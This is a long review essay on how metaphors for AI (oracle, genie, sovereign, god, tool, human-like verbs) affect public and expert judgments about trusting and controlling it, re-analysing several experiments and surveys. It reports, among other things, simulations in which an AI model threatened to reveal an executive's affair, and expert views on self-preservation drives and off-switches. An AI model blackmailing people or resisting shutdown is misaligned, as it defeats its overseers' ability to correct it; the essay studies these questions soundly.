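An oracle would tell a head nurse which weekly rota was best, and the nurse could ignore the answer. A genie would write and publish a rota when the nurse ordered one. A sovereign, told to keep the ward safely staffed, would decide for itself how to do that, and might hire people or close beds. The nurse can limit the oracle's influence by choosing whether to follow each answer, and the genie's by choosing what to order, but may have to get the sovereign's goal right at the start.

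A genie is both a servant, because it acts on its master's orders, and a supernatural power, because it can do things its master can't do, check or undo. This combination makes its obedience dangerous. In the folk tales, the genie grants the wish literally, and the wisher often regrets it. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whom Singler quotes, made the same point with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom "did what it was told" and caused a flood.

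One remedy is a genie that works out what its master means. Bostrom compared this to a super-butler, but pointed out that it would be close to a sovereign, since it would have to judge for itself what its master wanted. Another remedy is for the genie to predict the results of a command and ask for confirmation before acting, though this only helps if the master can understand the prediction.

The word "godlike" is also a poor guide to judging how to control an AI, because machines of all three types could be equally intelligent and people could still have good reasons to accept one and reject another.

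### How one scenario crowded out the others

Wulfsohn writes that the god scenario dominated their thoughts, even though they would have put its probability well below 50% if asked. Other possibilities "felt much less real", including slow progress towards superintelligence, a wait of hundreds of years for human-level AI, or people gaining direct control over a superintelligent machine.

The last of these is a judgment about control. If researchers had asked Wulfsohn how likely people were to lose control, they might have recorded a moderate answer and missed the effect, because the scenario changed what Wulfsohn thought about more than what Wulfsohn believed. To detect this, researchers could ask people to list the futures they consider possible, or to divide a research budget among several such futures.

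The scenario at first terrified Wulfsohn, who could not watch a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection without thinking of humanity's future powerlessness. But the thought of such an intelligence also excited Wulfsohn, who compared its appeal to Superman's.

Research on AI safety as a global public good eventually made Wulfsohn less preoccupied with the scenario, because it required thinking concretely about other outcomes. A special report in *The Economist* also helped, even though Wulfsohn disagreed with most of its arguments against worrying about human extinction. Wulfsohn thought that many people in AI safety might have had the same experience, and that their preoccupation could put off the public and the policymakers whose help they need. But the excitement had also drawn people into the field, including Wulfsohn.

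This is one person's recollection, and the comparison with a god may not have been the cause. Wulfsohn also mentions a very engaging blog post, the worries of famous people such as Stephen Hawking, and a professional habit of thinking about unlikely threats. A vivid description of a superintelligent machine might have had the same effect without any religious language.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

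Most people who use religious words about software are describing everyday experiences. Singler collected 181 Twitter posts from September 2014 to October 2019 that contained the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". Some came from people whose videos had suddenly become popular, and others from people who liked the music an app had recommended. The most popular post, from March 2018, quoted a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft: "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm."

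Only 26 of the posts (14%) had other religious elements, such as prayers, altars or "algorithm gods". Many of the rest may use "blessed" just to mean "lucky", and some are clearly jokes. Singler argues that jokes and metaphors can still influence beliefs, and that online conversation has helped new religious movements seem legitimate. That may be true, but the posts don't show that anyone who wrote or read them came to see software differently.

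The posts were mostly positive, and over the same five years Singler found only seven that said "cursed by the algorithm". This is weak evidence that the deity frame makes people grateful rather than afraid, because someone who had a bad day at work would be more likely to complain about Lyft than to use the word "cursed".

The posts are more interesting as evidence about control. Reed had asked how people could influence a god, and Singler found several answers in the posts: pay it, pray to it, be virtuous, be lucky or be chosen. People don't try to win the favour of a tool. But the Lyft driver did have little control, because the company's software assigns rides by rules that drivers can't see. The driver may already have recognised this and used religious language to express it.

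### Gods and robots in the mind

People may also associate AI with gods without saying so. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, asked 76 psychology students in France about their attitudes to gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions came from a scale about God and covered trust and other positive attitudes, as well as anger and disappointment. A cluster analysis of the answers grouped AI with robots and humans with animals, and placed gods closest to the group containing AI and robots.

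Students who were angry at or disappointed with gods tended to feel the same way about AI and robots, but those who trusted gods were only slightly more likely to trust the machines. Negative attitudes towards AI and robots explained about 43% of the variation in negative attitudes towards gods, compared with 7% for positive attitudes. Spatola and Urbanska suggest that people may simply group together everything that is "not like me", so the link doesn't show that the students thought of AI as divine.

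In a second experiment, 49 people had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. Half of the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and half were neutral, such as "silhouette". Just before each string, the screen showed another word or phrase for a quarter of a second, with rows of hash signs before and after to mask it. If two ideas are linked in someone's mind, seeing the first usually helps them recognize the second faster.

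| What appeared first | Neutral words (milliseconds) | Religious words (milliseconds) | Advantage for religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 662 | 603 | 59 |
| AI or robots | 652 | 593 | 59 |
| Humans or animals | 653 | 645 | 8 |
| An unrelated phrase | 662 | 660 | 2 |

In a study of 49 people, words for AI and robots sped up the recognition of religious words exactly as much as words for gods did. An equal effect seems implausible, because "god" is obviously related to "sanctuary" and "robot" isn't. With so few participants, chance may have made the link between robots and religion look stronger than it is. The masked words also appeared for a quarter of a second, which is long enough to read a word, so participants may have noticed what the experiment was about.

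Even if the association is real, it does not show what people conclude from it. Gods can be punishing or kind, and Spatola and Urbanska did not test whether the association came from fear, attraction or both. They also did not ask whether people should control AI.

### Thinking about God before taking advice

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people in total. The researchers prompted some participants to think about God, then measured how willing everyone was to consider an AI's recommendations on consumer choices, including entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. People who had thought about God relied less on human advisers and were more open to AI.

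The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so gives them less reason to prefer a human's advice. Two of the experiments supported this explanation. Another tested whether AI might benefit from seeming as mysterious as God, and found no evidence that it does.

Karataş and Cutright also analysed data from 21 countries (n = 53,563) on the use of robo-advisors, programs that manage investments. They reported that the data agreed with their experiments, though this evidence is only correlational.

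In *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Cutright suggests that businesses that use AI could include subtle reminders of "the smallness of mankind" in their communications, through cues about God or other things that inspire awe.

### The failed replication

A business that followed this advice would probably gain very little. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. None of the five effects differed significantly from zero. FORRT records the replication as failed in its catalogue and lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four effects.

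These average 0.02, which corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of 0.04. The original experiments averaged about 308 people each. If they compared two equal groups, each would have had only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect that small. The original run of successes would therefore have been very unlikely if the true effect had always been this small.

The two main remaining explanations are that something about the original participants or circumstances made the effect much larger, or that choices about what to run, analyse and publish made the first results look stronger than they were. Moore and colleagues don't claim to know why the results differed, and conclude only that the evidence is "less compelling" than the original paper suggested.

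In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) said that the size of the effect might depend on whether participants complied with the task and on what they already thought of AI.

Poor compliance would weaken the effect, because a person who ignores an instruction to think about God is no different from someone who never received it. But if thinking about God has an effect of 0.3 on those who follow the instruction, about 87% of participants would have to ignore it for the average to fall to 0.04.

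Limiting the analysis to people who complied could also bias the comparison. Those who write sincerely about God are probably more religious than those who don't, and the comparison group isn't selected in a similar way. Religious people may already be more open to AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans with stronger religious belief and engagement were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. The groups could therefore differ even if thinking about God had no effect on anyone's views.

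The point about existing attitudes is more plausible. Views of AI changed quickly in these years, and people who already accept its recommendations have less room to become more accepting. But an effect that depends on existing attitudes is much narrower than the one the original paper reported. To defend it, the researchers would need to run a new preregistered experiment in which they measure attitudes first and predict which participants will respond.

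On balance, Moore and colleagues have the better case, though they did not rerun the other three original experiments, one of which supported the smallness explanation. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a Japanese study with samples of 168 and 120, found that writing about God made people feel smaller. This supports the first step of the explanation, but feeling smaller does not necessarily lead people to take a computer's advice.

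These experiments also don't test the deity metaphor directly, because they prompted thoughts of God without describing AI as a god. Karataş and Cutright themselves attributed AI's advantage to humans seeming fallible, not to AI seeming divine. So neither the original results nor the failed replication can show whether calling an AI a god makes people trust it, as the correlation between trust and "god" metaphors might suggest.

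### Do people expect smarter machines to be more moral?

The orthogonality thesis in philosophy holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so an all-knowing machine need not be kind. For *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 people in Britain to test whether ordinary people think this way.

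In the first pilot study, some participants read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, while others read that it would never match people. The second described an invented system called OmegaAI, which either identified a promising vaccine within minutes or gave useless answers. Later experiments described a breakthrough that suddenly made OmegaAI superhuman, or a pill that did the same for a man called Tom.

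The table gives effect sizes (*d*) for how an AI's higher intelligence changed people's views of it in the four experiments with the clearest figures. In the last two, *d* is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the first two. An asterisk marks a rating of how much participants thought the AI wanted to help people, avoid harm and be fair.

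| Experiment | What people judged | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A (331 people) | Future AI, said to surpass humans or never to match them | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pilot B (374) | OmegaAI, with a good or a useless vaccine proposal | 0.63 | 1.13 | −0.22 |
| Study 2b (170 judged the AI) | OmegaAI, before and after it became superhuman | 1.07\* | 1.05 | −0.17 |
| Study 3 (187 judged the AI) | How far becoming superhuman would change OmegaAI | 0.92\* | 0.78 | 0.46 |

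People consistently expected a smarter AI to be more moral. In the later studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation. People expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to know more about morality and, to a lesser extent, to care more about others.

In Pilot A, even readers who were told that AI would surpass humans rated its future morality at only 3.2 out of 7 on average. They also rated it as less moral than a human, and as more dangerous (5.1) than trustworthy (3.8). The expectation that intelligence brings goodness made AI look less bad to them, but they still did not see it as a benevolent god.

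Perceived danger rose in four of the nine experiments, fell slightly in two, and did not clearly fall in the other three. The two slight falls are weak evidence because both had Bayes factors of about 1.

The kind of story may explain part of this. The vaccine story makes intelligence look useful, and Myers and Everett acknowledge that it mixed intelligence with good results. The story about AI surpassing all humans makes intelligence look like a rival's advantage. But the kind of story can't be the whole explanation, because Studies 2b and 3 used much the same story and got opposite results. People who rated OmegaAI twice found it slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough, while those asked directly about the change said the danger would increase. The direct question may have reminded them that a more capable machine can do more damage.

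Greater intelligence seemed to improve people's views of the AI more than their views of Tom. In Study 2b, trust in Tom barely changed after the pill (*d* = 0.12), and people thought he was more dangerous than before (*d* = 0.29). But OmegaAI started at least 1.8 points below Tom on the 7-point trust scale, so its rating had much more room to rise.

Myers and Everett worry that people who expect smarter AI to be safer will see less need for safety work. They accept that today's more capable systems tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this to the training companies give them. If so, people could be right about current AI but wrong about the reason, and could go on trusting a later system whose maker had skipped that training. The concern is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure opinions on safety work or regulation.

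Like the Corion experiments, these changed what people believed about a machine and not which metaphor described it.

### Deference, fear or both

The best guess is that the deity frame produces both trust and fear. Pilot A came closest to using this frame when it described machines far more intelligent than humans, and that description raised both trust and perceived danger. Wulfsohn felt terror and excitement about the same scenario. Trust and fear needn't conflict, since people can trust a surgeon's skill and still fear the operation.

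The stories in Pilot A raised the expected intelligence of AI by 1.47 standard deviations. If the word "god" raised it by 0.3, and the other effects shrank in proportion, perceived danger would rise by about 0.14 and trust by about 0.08. To have an 80% chance of detecting these effects, a study would need roughly 800 people per group for danger and about 2,400 for trust. The effects might be larger, because the word also suggests power and worship.

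Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing AI to a god changes people's judgments about controlling it. None of these studies described the same AI as a god to some people and in other terms to others, and then asked who could or should control it. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports a study in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. The study came close to using the comparison, but the researchers decided against encouraging people to think of automation as God-like because that could have interfered with their measure of religious conviction.

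A test of the god metaphor would reveal more if it asked what should happen when the AI and the people in charge of it disagree, rather than only whether the AI should have an off-switch. Most Americans already want an off-switch, so fear could raise support only slightly, and any deference could cancel out that rise. In a disagreement, someone who thinks of the AI as a wise god may want the humans to give way, while someone who thinks of it as a dangerous one may want them to overrule it but doubt that they could.

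## Human-like wording, plain definitions and explicit warnings

A journalist who writes that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" is comparing it to a person, though the metaphor is much less obvious than calling it a god. Critics worry that such wording makes people overestimate AI, trust it too much or blame it for what companies do. Hou and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphic language has these effects. They also asked about human control, which the researchers who studied gods and servants did not.

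### The same articles with different verbs

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Most of them read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). The researchers took the articles from sources such as MIT Technology Review, OpenAI and Nvidia, and made two versions of each, one with human-like wording and one with plain wording.

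The versions differed in two ways. The human-like one used verbs that normally describe people, such as "thinks about" where the plain one used "processes". It also presented the AI as the one acting, as in "AI is crafting content", where the plain one said "AI is being used to produce content". Because the plain version treated AI as an instrument that people use, the experiment came close to comparing the tool frame with a description of AI as an agent.

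A fifth group instead read three articles warning about the dangers of AI, including one about simulations in which an AI model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

The researchers excluded everyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That left 815 people, of whom 366 had read a human-like version, 352 a plain version and 97 the warning.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers turned the answers into 13 outcomes and compared how much each changed in the human-like and plain groups.

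With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 Bayes factors favoured no effect by at least 3 to 1. The factor for loss of control was 7.1. The only inconclusive result was about whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The count of 12 slightly overstates the breadth of the evidence, because one outcome is an average of six others and the three responsibility rankings always add up to the same total.

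Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Those who read articles that described language models in human-like terms did not adopt that wording (a factor of 18 in favour of no difference), whereas people who saw environmental campaigns that used war language later used more of it themselves.

### How small an effect the experiment could miss

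With 366 readers in one group and 352 in the other, the combined comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.21. It had about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the average for political metaphors, and less than a 10% chance of detecting 0.04, the average for metaphorical words.

Bayes factors don't remove this problem, because they depend on how large the researchers expect any effect would be. For the questions about control, Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of half a point on a five-point scale. Their published p-values imply that individual changes on this measure had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so half a point is an effect size of about 0.6, several times the average effect of a metaphor.

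The following formula gives the approximate factor in favour of no effect:

BF = √(1 + τ²/s²) × e^(−z²τ² / (2τ² + 2s²))

Here τ is the typical effect the researchers expect, *s* is the standard error, and *z* is the observed difference divided by *s*. The human-like wording left people about 0.03 points more worried about losing control than the plain wording did, and *s* is about 0.058, so *z* is about 0.5. If τ is 0.5, the factor is 7.6, close to the published 7.1, but if τ is 0.08, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.1, the factor is only 1.6.

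So the same data are strong evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence for or against a small one. Plausible effect sizes range from about −0.10 to 0.18, which includes the average effect of a political metaphor.

Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis expecting smaller effects and described the results as "generally consistent". The evidence mostly pointed in the same direction but was much weaker. When they analysed each technology separately, 17 of the 26 results originally favoured no effect by at least 3 to 1, but only 5 did after they halved the expected effect.

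For language models alone, the result on control was inconclusive even with the original assumption (a factor of 1.9). People who read the human-like version became about 0.12 points more worried relative to those who read the plain version, an effect size of about 0.15. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. Chance could easily explain both differences. Critics of human-like language are mostly concerned about chatbots, where the experiment provides the least evidence about control.

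The results therefore make a large immediate effect very unlikely, but not a small one.

### Could anything change the answers about control?

The group that read the warning was meant to show that a text could change people's answers. The table shows how much each group's average answers changed. Higher scores mean more worry about losing control, more faith in safety testing and a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

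| Articles | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warning | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The warning clearly made people think worse of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, so by the researchers' own test, the experiment did not show that a text could change answers about control.

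However, that test is flawed because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. For example, an earlier question was whether AI can influence people's opinions, while a later one was whether humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. This is probably why scores fell in every group, so the warning group should not be judged by whether its score stayed the same.

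Comparing the groups with each other makes more sense, since they all answered the same questions. Scores fell by 0.14 points after the warning, by 0.35 after the articles on language models and by 0.72 after those on recommendation systems. Going by the published figures, a gap as large as the one between the warning and the language model articles would occur by chance only about 2 times in 100. The warning probably made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that the questions can detect a change. The published analysis did not include this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

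### Trust and blame

Earlier research also found that human-like wording had little overall effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description, and the other had a plain one. People chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would work better for its users, or both.

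They chose the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions. With nearly 5,000 choices on each, the margin of error is at least 1.4 percentage points, and a strong general preference is very unlikely.

The type of product made some difference. For recommendation systems and for personal assistants, 56% of people trusted the product with the human-like description more. This preference appeared in both of Inie and colleagues' studies, even though the second used a different kind of human-like language. For drones, people preferred the plain description in the first study but not in the second. Perhaps people like a personal assistant to seem human and would rather that a drone didn't. Participants had to choose one of the two descriptions, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils, so a preference for one description doesn't mean that they trusted the product.

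The best evidence for an effect of grammar comes from Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

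Petersen and Almor concluded that the agent version made students with little experience of AI blame the AI more, and made students in general blame the company less. These effects appear only in statistical models that take account of experience with AI, not in the averages. On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 out of 100 in the agent version and 49 in the other. They rated the company's at 72 and 69, so students who read the agent version blamed the company slightly more.

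The researchers reply that averages are uninformative here because so many students answered 0, 50 or 100. This is fair, but an effect that depends on the choice of statistical model, in a sample of 122, may not replicate. The two versions also differed in substance. "Made an error" implies that the AI was at fault, and only the instrument version mentioned that Dr. A.I. relied on "the company's data".

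Hou and colleagues had about six times as many readers and excluded anyone with a background in computer science, which should have made their sample easier to influence. Their results favoured no effect on how much responsibility readers assigned to the user, the developer or the AI. The portrait experiment did find a shift in blame, but the AI in one of its versions actually acted more independently.

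### Definitions and metaphors written for advocates

The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit, designs messages for advocates and tests them on the public. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. According to the institute, this addition immediately made people see AI less as a force taking over and more as a technology that humans can control.

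This is a change in a judgment about control, which is rare in research on how people describe AI. But the evidence comes from conversations. The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement describes six focus groups with 36 people in total, and two rounds of 50 one-to-one interviews. The institute doesn't report how many participants changed their minds. Some people in the focus groups may have gone along with the others or said what they thought the moderator wanted to hear.

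The interviews also didn't test the definition by itself. In the second round, every text began with the definition and then made other claims, such as that people take part in every stage of AI or that the public can hold corporations accountable. An interviewee who concluded that humans can control AI may have been responding to those claims.

The institute also ran a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five similar definitions. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and on average people answered nine questions about AI more accurately. But everyone read a definition, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the improvement. The first of three larger experiments included people who read nothing, but the institute has published no effect sizes for the definitions.

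Three published experiments, run between July 2022 and March 2023, tested 32 texts on 7,867 participants. Roughly 225 people read each text. The metaphors varied, so that AI "echoes" society's biases in some texts and "amplifies" them in others. The table compares the scores, from 0 to 100, of people who read a text and people who read nothing.

| Text | Statement | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
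| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 |
| AI echoes bias and the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 |
| People are involved at every stage of AI | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 |
| People are involved at every stage, and so are their biases | AI doesn't need humans | −6.2 |

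The first result was not significant. The fourth and one of the last two were significant only at the looser 10% level. FrameWorks Institute gives no standard deviations, and it labels these changes as percentages in its charts, which may not be the same as points on the scale. If they are points and the standard deviation was 20, a change of 6.5 would be an effect size of about 0.33, and a change of 4.0 would be 0.2.

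Some of these results could be due to chance. The experiments compared each of 32 texts with no text on at least five sets of questions, for a total of at least 160 comparisons. Even if none of the texts had any effect, about eight of every 160 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level. The institute does not report preregistering the experiments or correcting for multiple comparisons.

The results also don't show that the metaphors themselves caused the changes. The echo metaphor had little effect until the text added a claim about power. Changes of up to 7.2 followed an almost entirely literal explanation that AI trained on biased data gives biased results. People who read that AI echoes bias have just been told that AI is biased, so it is not surprising that they are more likely to agree that biased AI does harm. The institute would have had to compare "echo" with a plain word such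 as "reproduces" in the same text to measure what the metaphor adds.

### Can people control a machine that isn't aware?

FrameWorks Institute attributes fear of an AI takeover to the misconception that AI is like human intelligence. Its guide for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), identifies two "unproductive storylines", that AI is an autonomous threat to humanity and that AI is inevitable progress. Avoiding the first may be sensible for a campaign against biased software, since people who are thinking about extinction may pay less attention to how a welfare office uses an algorithm.

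But people disagree about whether the fear is mistaken, and a definition of AI can't settle that argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) explain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics respond that this danger is speculative, and that talking about it draws attention away from present harms and serves the interests of technology companies.

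A lack of awareness also doesn't make a machine controllable. A computer virus isn't aware of anything, yet its author may be unable to stop it once it spreads. In the experiments on Corion, people who read that the assistant had feelings also assumed that it was more autonomous. Conversely, people who learn from the institute's definition that AI isn't conscious may assume that it can't act independently. If so, the definition would reassure them for a bad reason. Defining AI as a way to find patterns also leaves out much of what AI agents do.

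The guide also advises against metaphors that imply that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. Avoiding them may make a text more accurate, but the experiment by Hou and colleagues gives little reason to expect a noticeable change in readers' opinions. The guide itself doesn't follow this advice strictly, since one of its recommended sentences says that AI "turns up the volume" on bias.

### When a text adds a claim

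The findings on verbs and on definitions are compatible. Someone who reads that a model "decides" instead of "produces an output" may learn nothing new, just as nobody thinks a printer has a will because it "refuses" to print. But someone who reads a definition of AI as lacking awareness, or a warning that people may lose control of it, encounters a new claim about the machine, as readers of the Corion descriptions did.

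Hoes and Gilardi tested claims of this kind in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to human existence. They rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw no headlines did, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a 10-point version of the scale, the difference was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, than about catastrophe, and the headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about those harms. This is evidence against the institute's worry that talk of an AI takeover distracts from other problems.

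Even five headlines can therefore change a risk judgment slightly, but the change may not lead anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as job losses and mental health problems.

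The difference between claims and wording can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because their methods differ too. FrameWorks Institute compared a text with no text, or people's views before and after reading, while Hou and colleagues compared two versions of the same text. Both versions of the articles on language models included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models work. That claim may affect readers' views on control so much that the choice of verb adds little.

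Hou and colleagues varied both the wording and the subject of their articles, so their data allow a more direct comparison of the two. Human-like verbs changed worry about losing control by about 0.03 points. People who had read about language models were 0.37 points more worried than people who had read about recommendation systems, a difference of almost 0.5 standard deviations.

The articles' subject may have mattered because it affected which AI people had in mind. After several pages about film recommendations, someone asked whether humans could turn off an advanced AI system may think of Netflix, which seems unlikely to resist. In that case the articles changed which system people were judging, not their opinion of any particular system. Second Raven's interviews pointed to a similar problem.

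Hou and colleagues' null result may not apply to nouns such as "servant" or "god", which they did not test and which suggest more about who gives the orders than "decides" does. A writer who wants to change what readers think about control of the hospital rota software would still do better to say whether the nurse can stop the rota from going out.

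## Whether metaphors shift the judgments of experts

Most participants in the experiments on describing AI had no special knowledge of it. Experts might be harder to influence, because they know far more about AI than a word like "tool" conveys. But nobody has yet studied a machine far more intelligent than people, so experts may also have to rely on comparisons when they think about one.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on the most common objections to AI safety concerns in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

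### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Experts who agreed with one of the first three statements in the table tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
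|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

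The third statement is about whether people *can* control AI, a question that surveys of the public rarely include. Only about a third of the experts thought an off-switch would always work. Those who wanted advanced AI soon were more confident about this (3.4 on average) than those who never wanted it (1.8).

These are clusters of statements, and the experts did not divide neatly into two camps. If the same people rated every statement, at least 20% agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them, because the shares who agreed with each, 43% and 77%, add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention.

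Safety researchers and academics also differ less on the "tool" statement than on the judgments it supposedly explains. They are about half a point apart on whether AIs will be tools, but more than 1.6 points apart on the off-switch and on whether people overstate the risks. If the choice between "tool" and "agent" explained the whole disagreement, the gap on the "tool" statement would probably be larger. The evidence is thin, though, since only seven safety researchers seem to have answered (all nine of their averages are exact multiples of one-seventh).

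Experts who knew AI safety terms were less likely to hold "tool" beliefs about AI. One term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Among those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools, compared with 41% of the others.

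Only about 20 to 25 people knew each term that well. Chance could easily explain the second gap, though probably not the first. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the claim that people overstate the risks, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

### Why the metaphor may not have come first

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, saying Field showed that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety arguments differs. But Field's survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and they then learn the vocabulary at work. Their worry would explain their knowledge, rather than the other way round.

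The same problem applies to the metaphors. Field named the clusters, and the respondents did not choose between "tool" and "agent". Only one of the nine statements contains the word "tools", and it also makes a technical claim, that AIs will lack goals of their own. An engineer who reached this conclusion after years of work on language models might well call AI a tool, but the metaphor would then result from the engineer's opinion.

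Some experts may also have had different systems in mind. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent complained that people assume warnings about catastrophe are only about large language models. Another objected that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Both could be right, because the first was talking about future systems and the second about present ones.

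Field also ran a small randomised experiment in which each expert read one of four texts and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither advanced AI nor extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the effects of the four texts did not clearly differ.

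Field takes this as support for the idea that experts have robust worldviews, but the 87 people who got past the reading, about 22 per text, are a small sample for that conclusion. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the effect size was at least about 0.84. Even if Field adjusted for earlier answers and they correlated at 0.7 with the later ones, the effect size would still need to be about 0.6. The texts also gave arguments and scenarios, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of a metaphor.

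### Two descriptions of full automation

Much larger surveys show that wording can change experts' answers. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly assigned them different versions of several questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 1,714 respondents predicted when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 predicted when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

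An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers nevertheless expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades after they could do every task. The table gives the year by which their combined forecasts reached a 50% chance. The first two rows come from earlier surveys.

| Survey | All researchers surveyed | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
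|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 survey, already showed the gap. AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers again, and the headline of its report on the 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The 2023 forecasts are therefore out of date, but the gap between the two questions is still informative.

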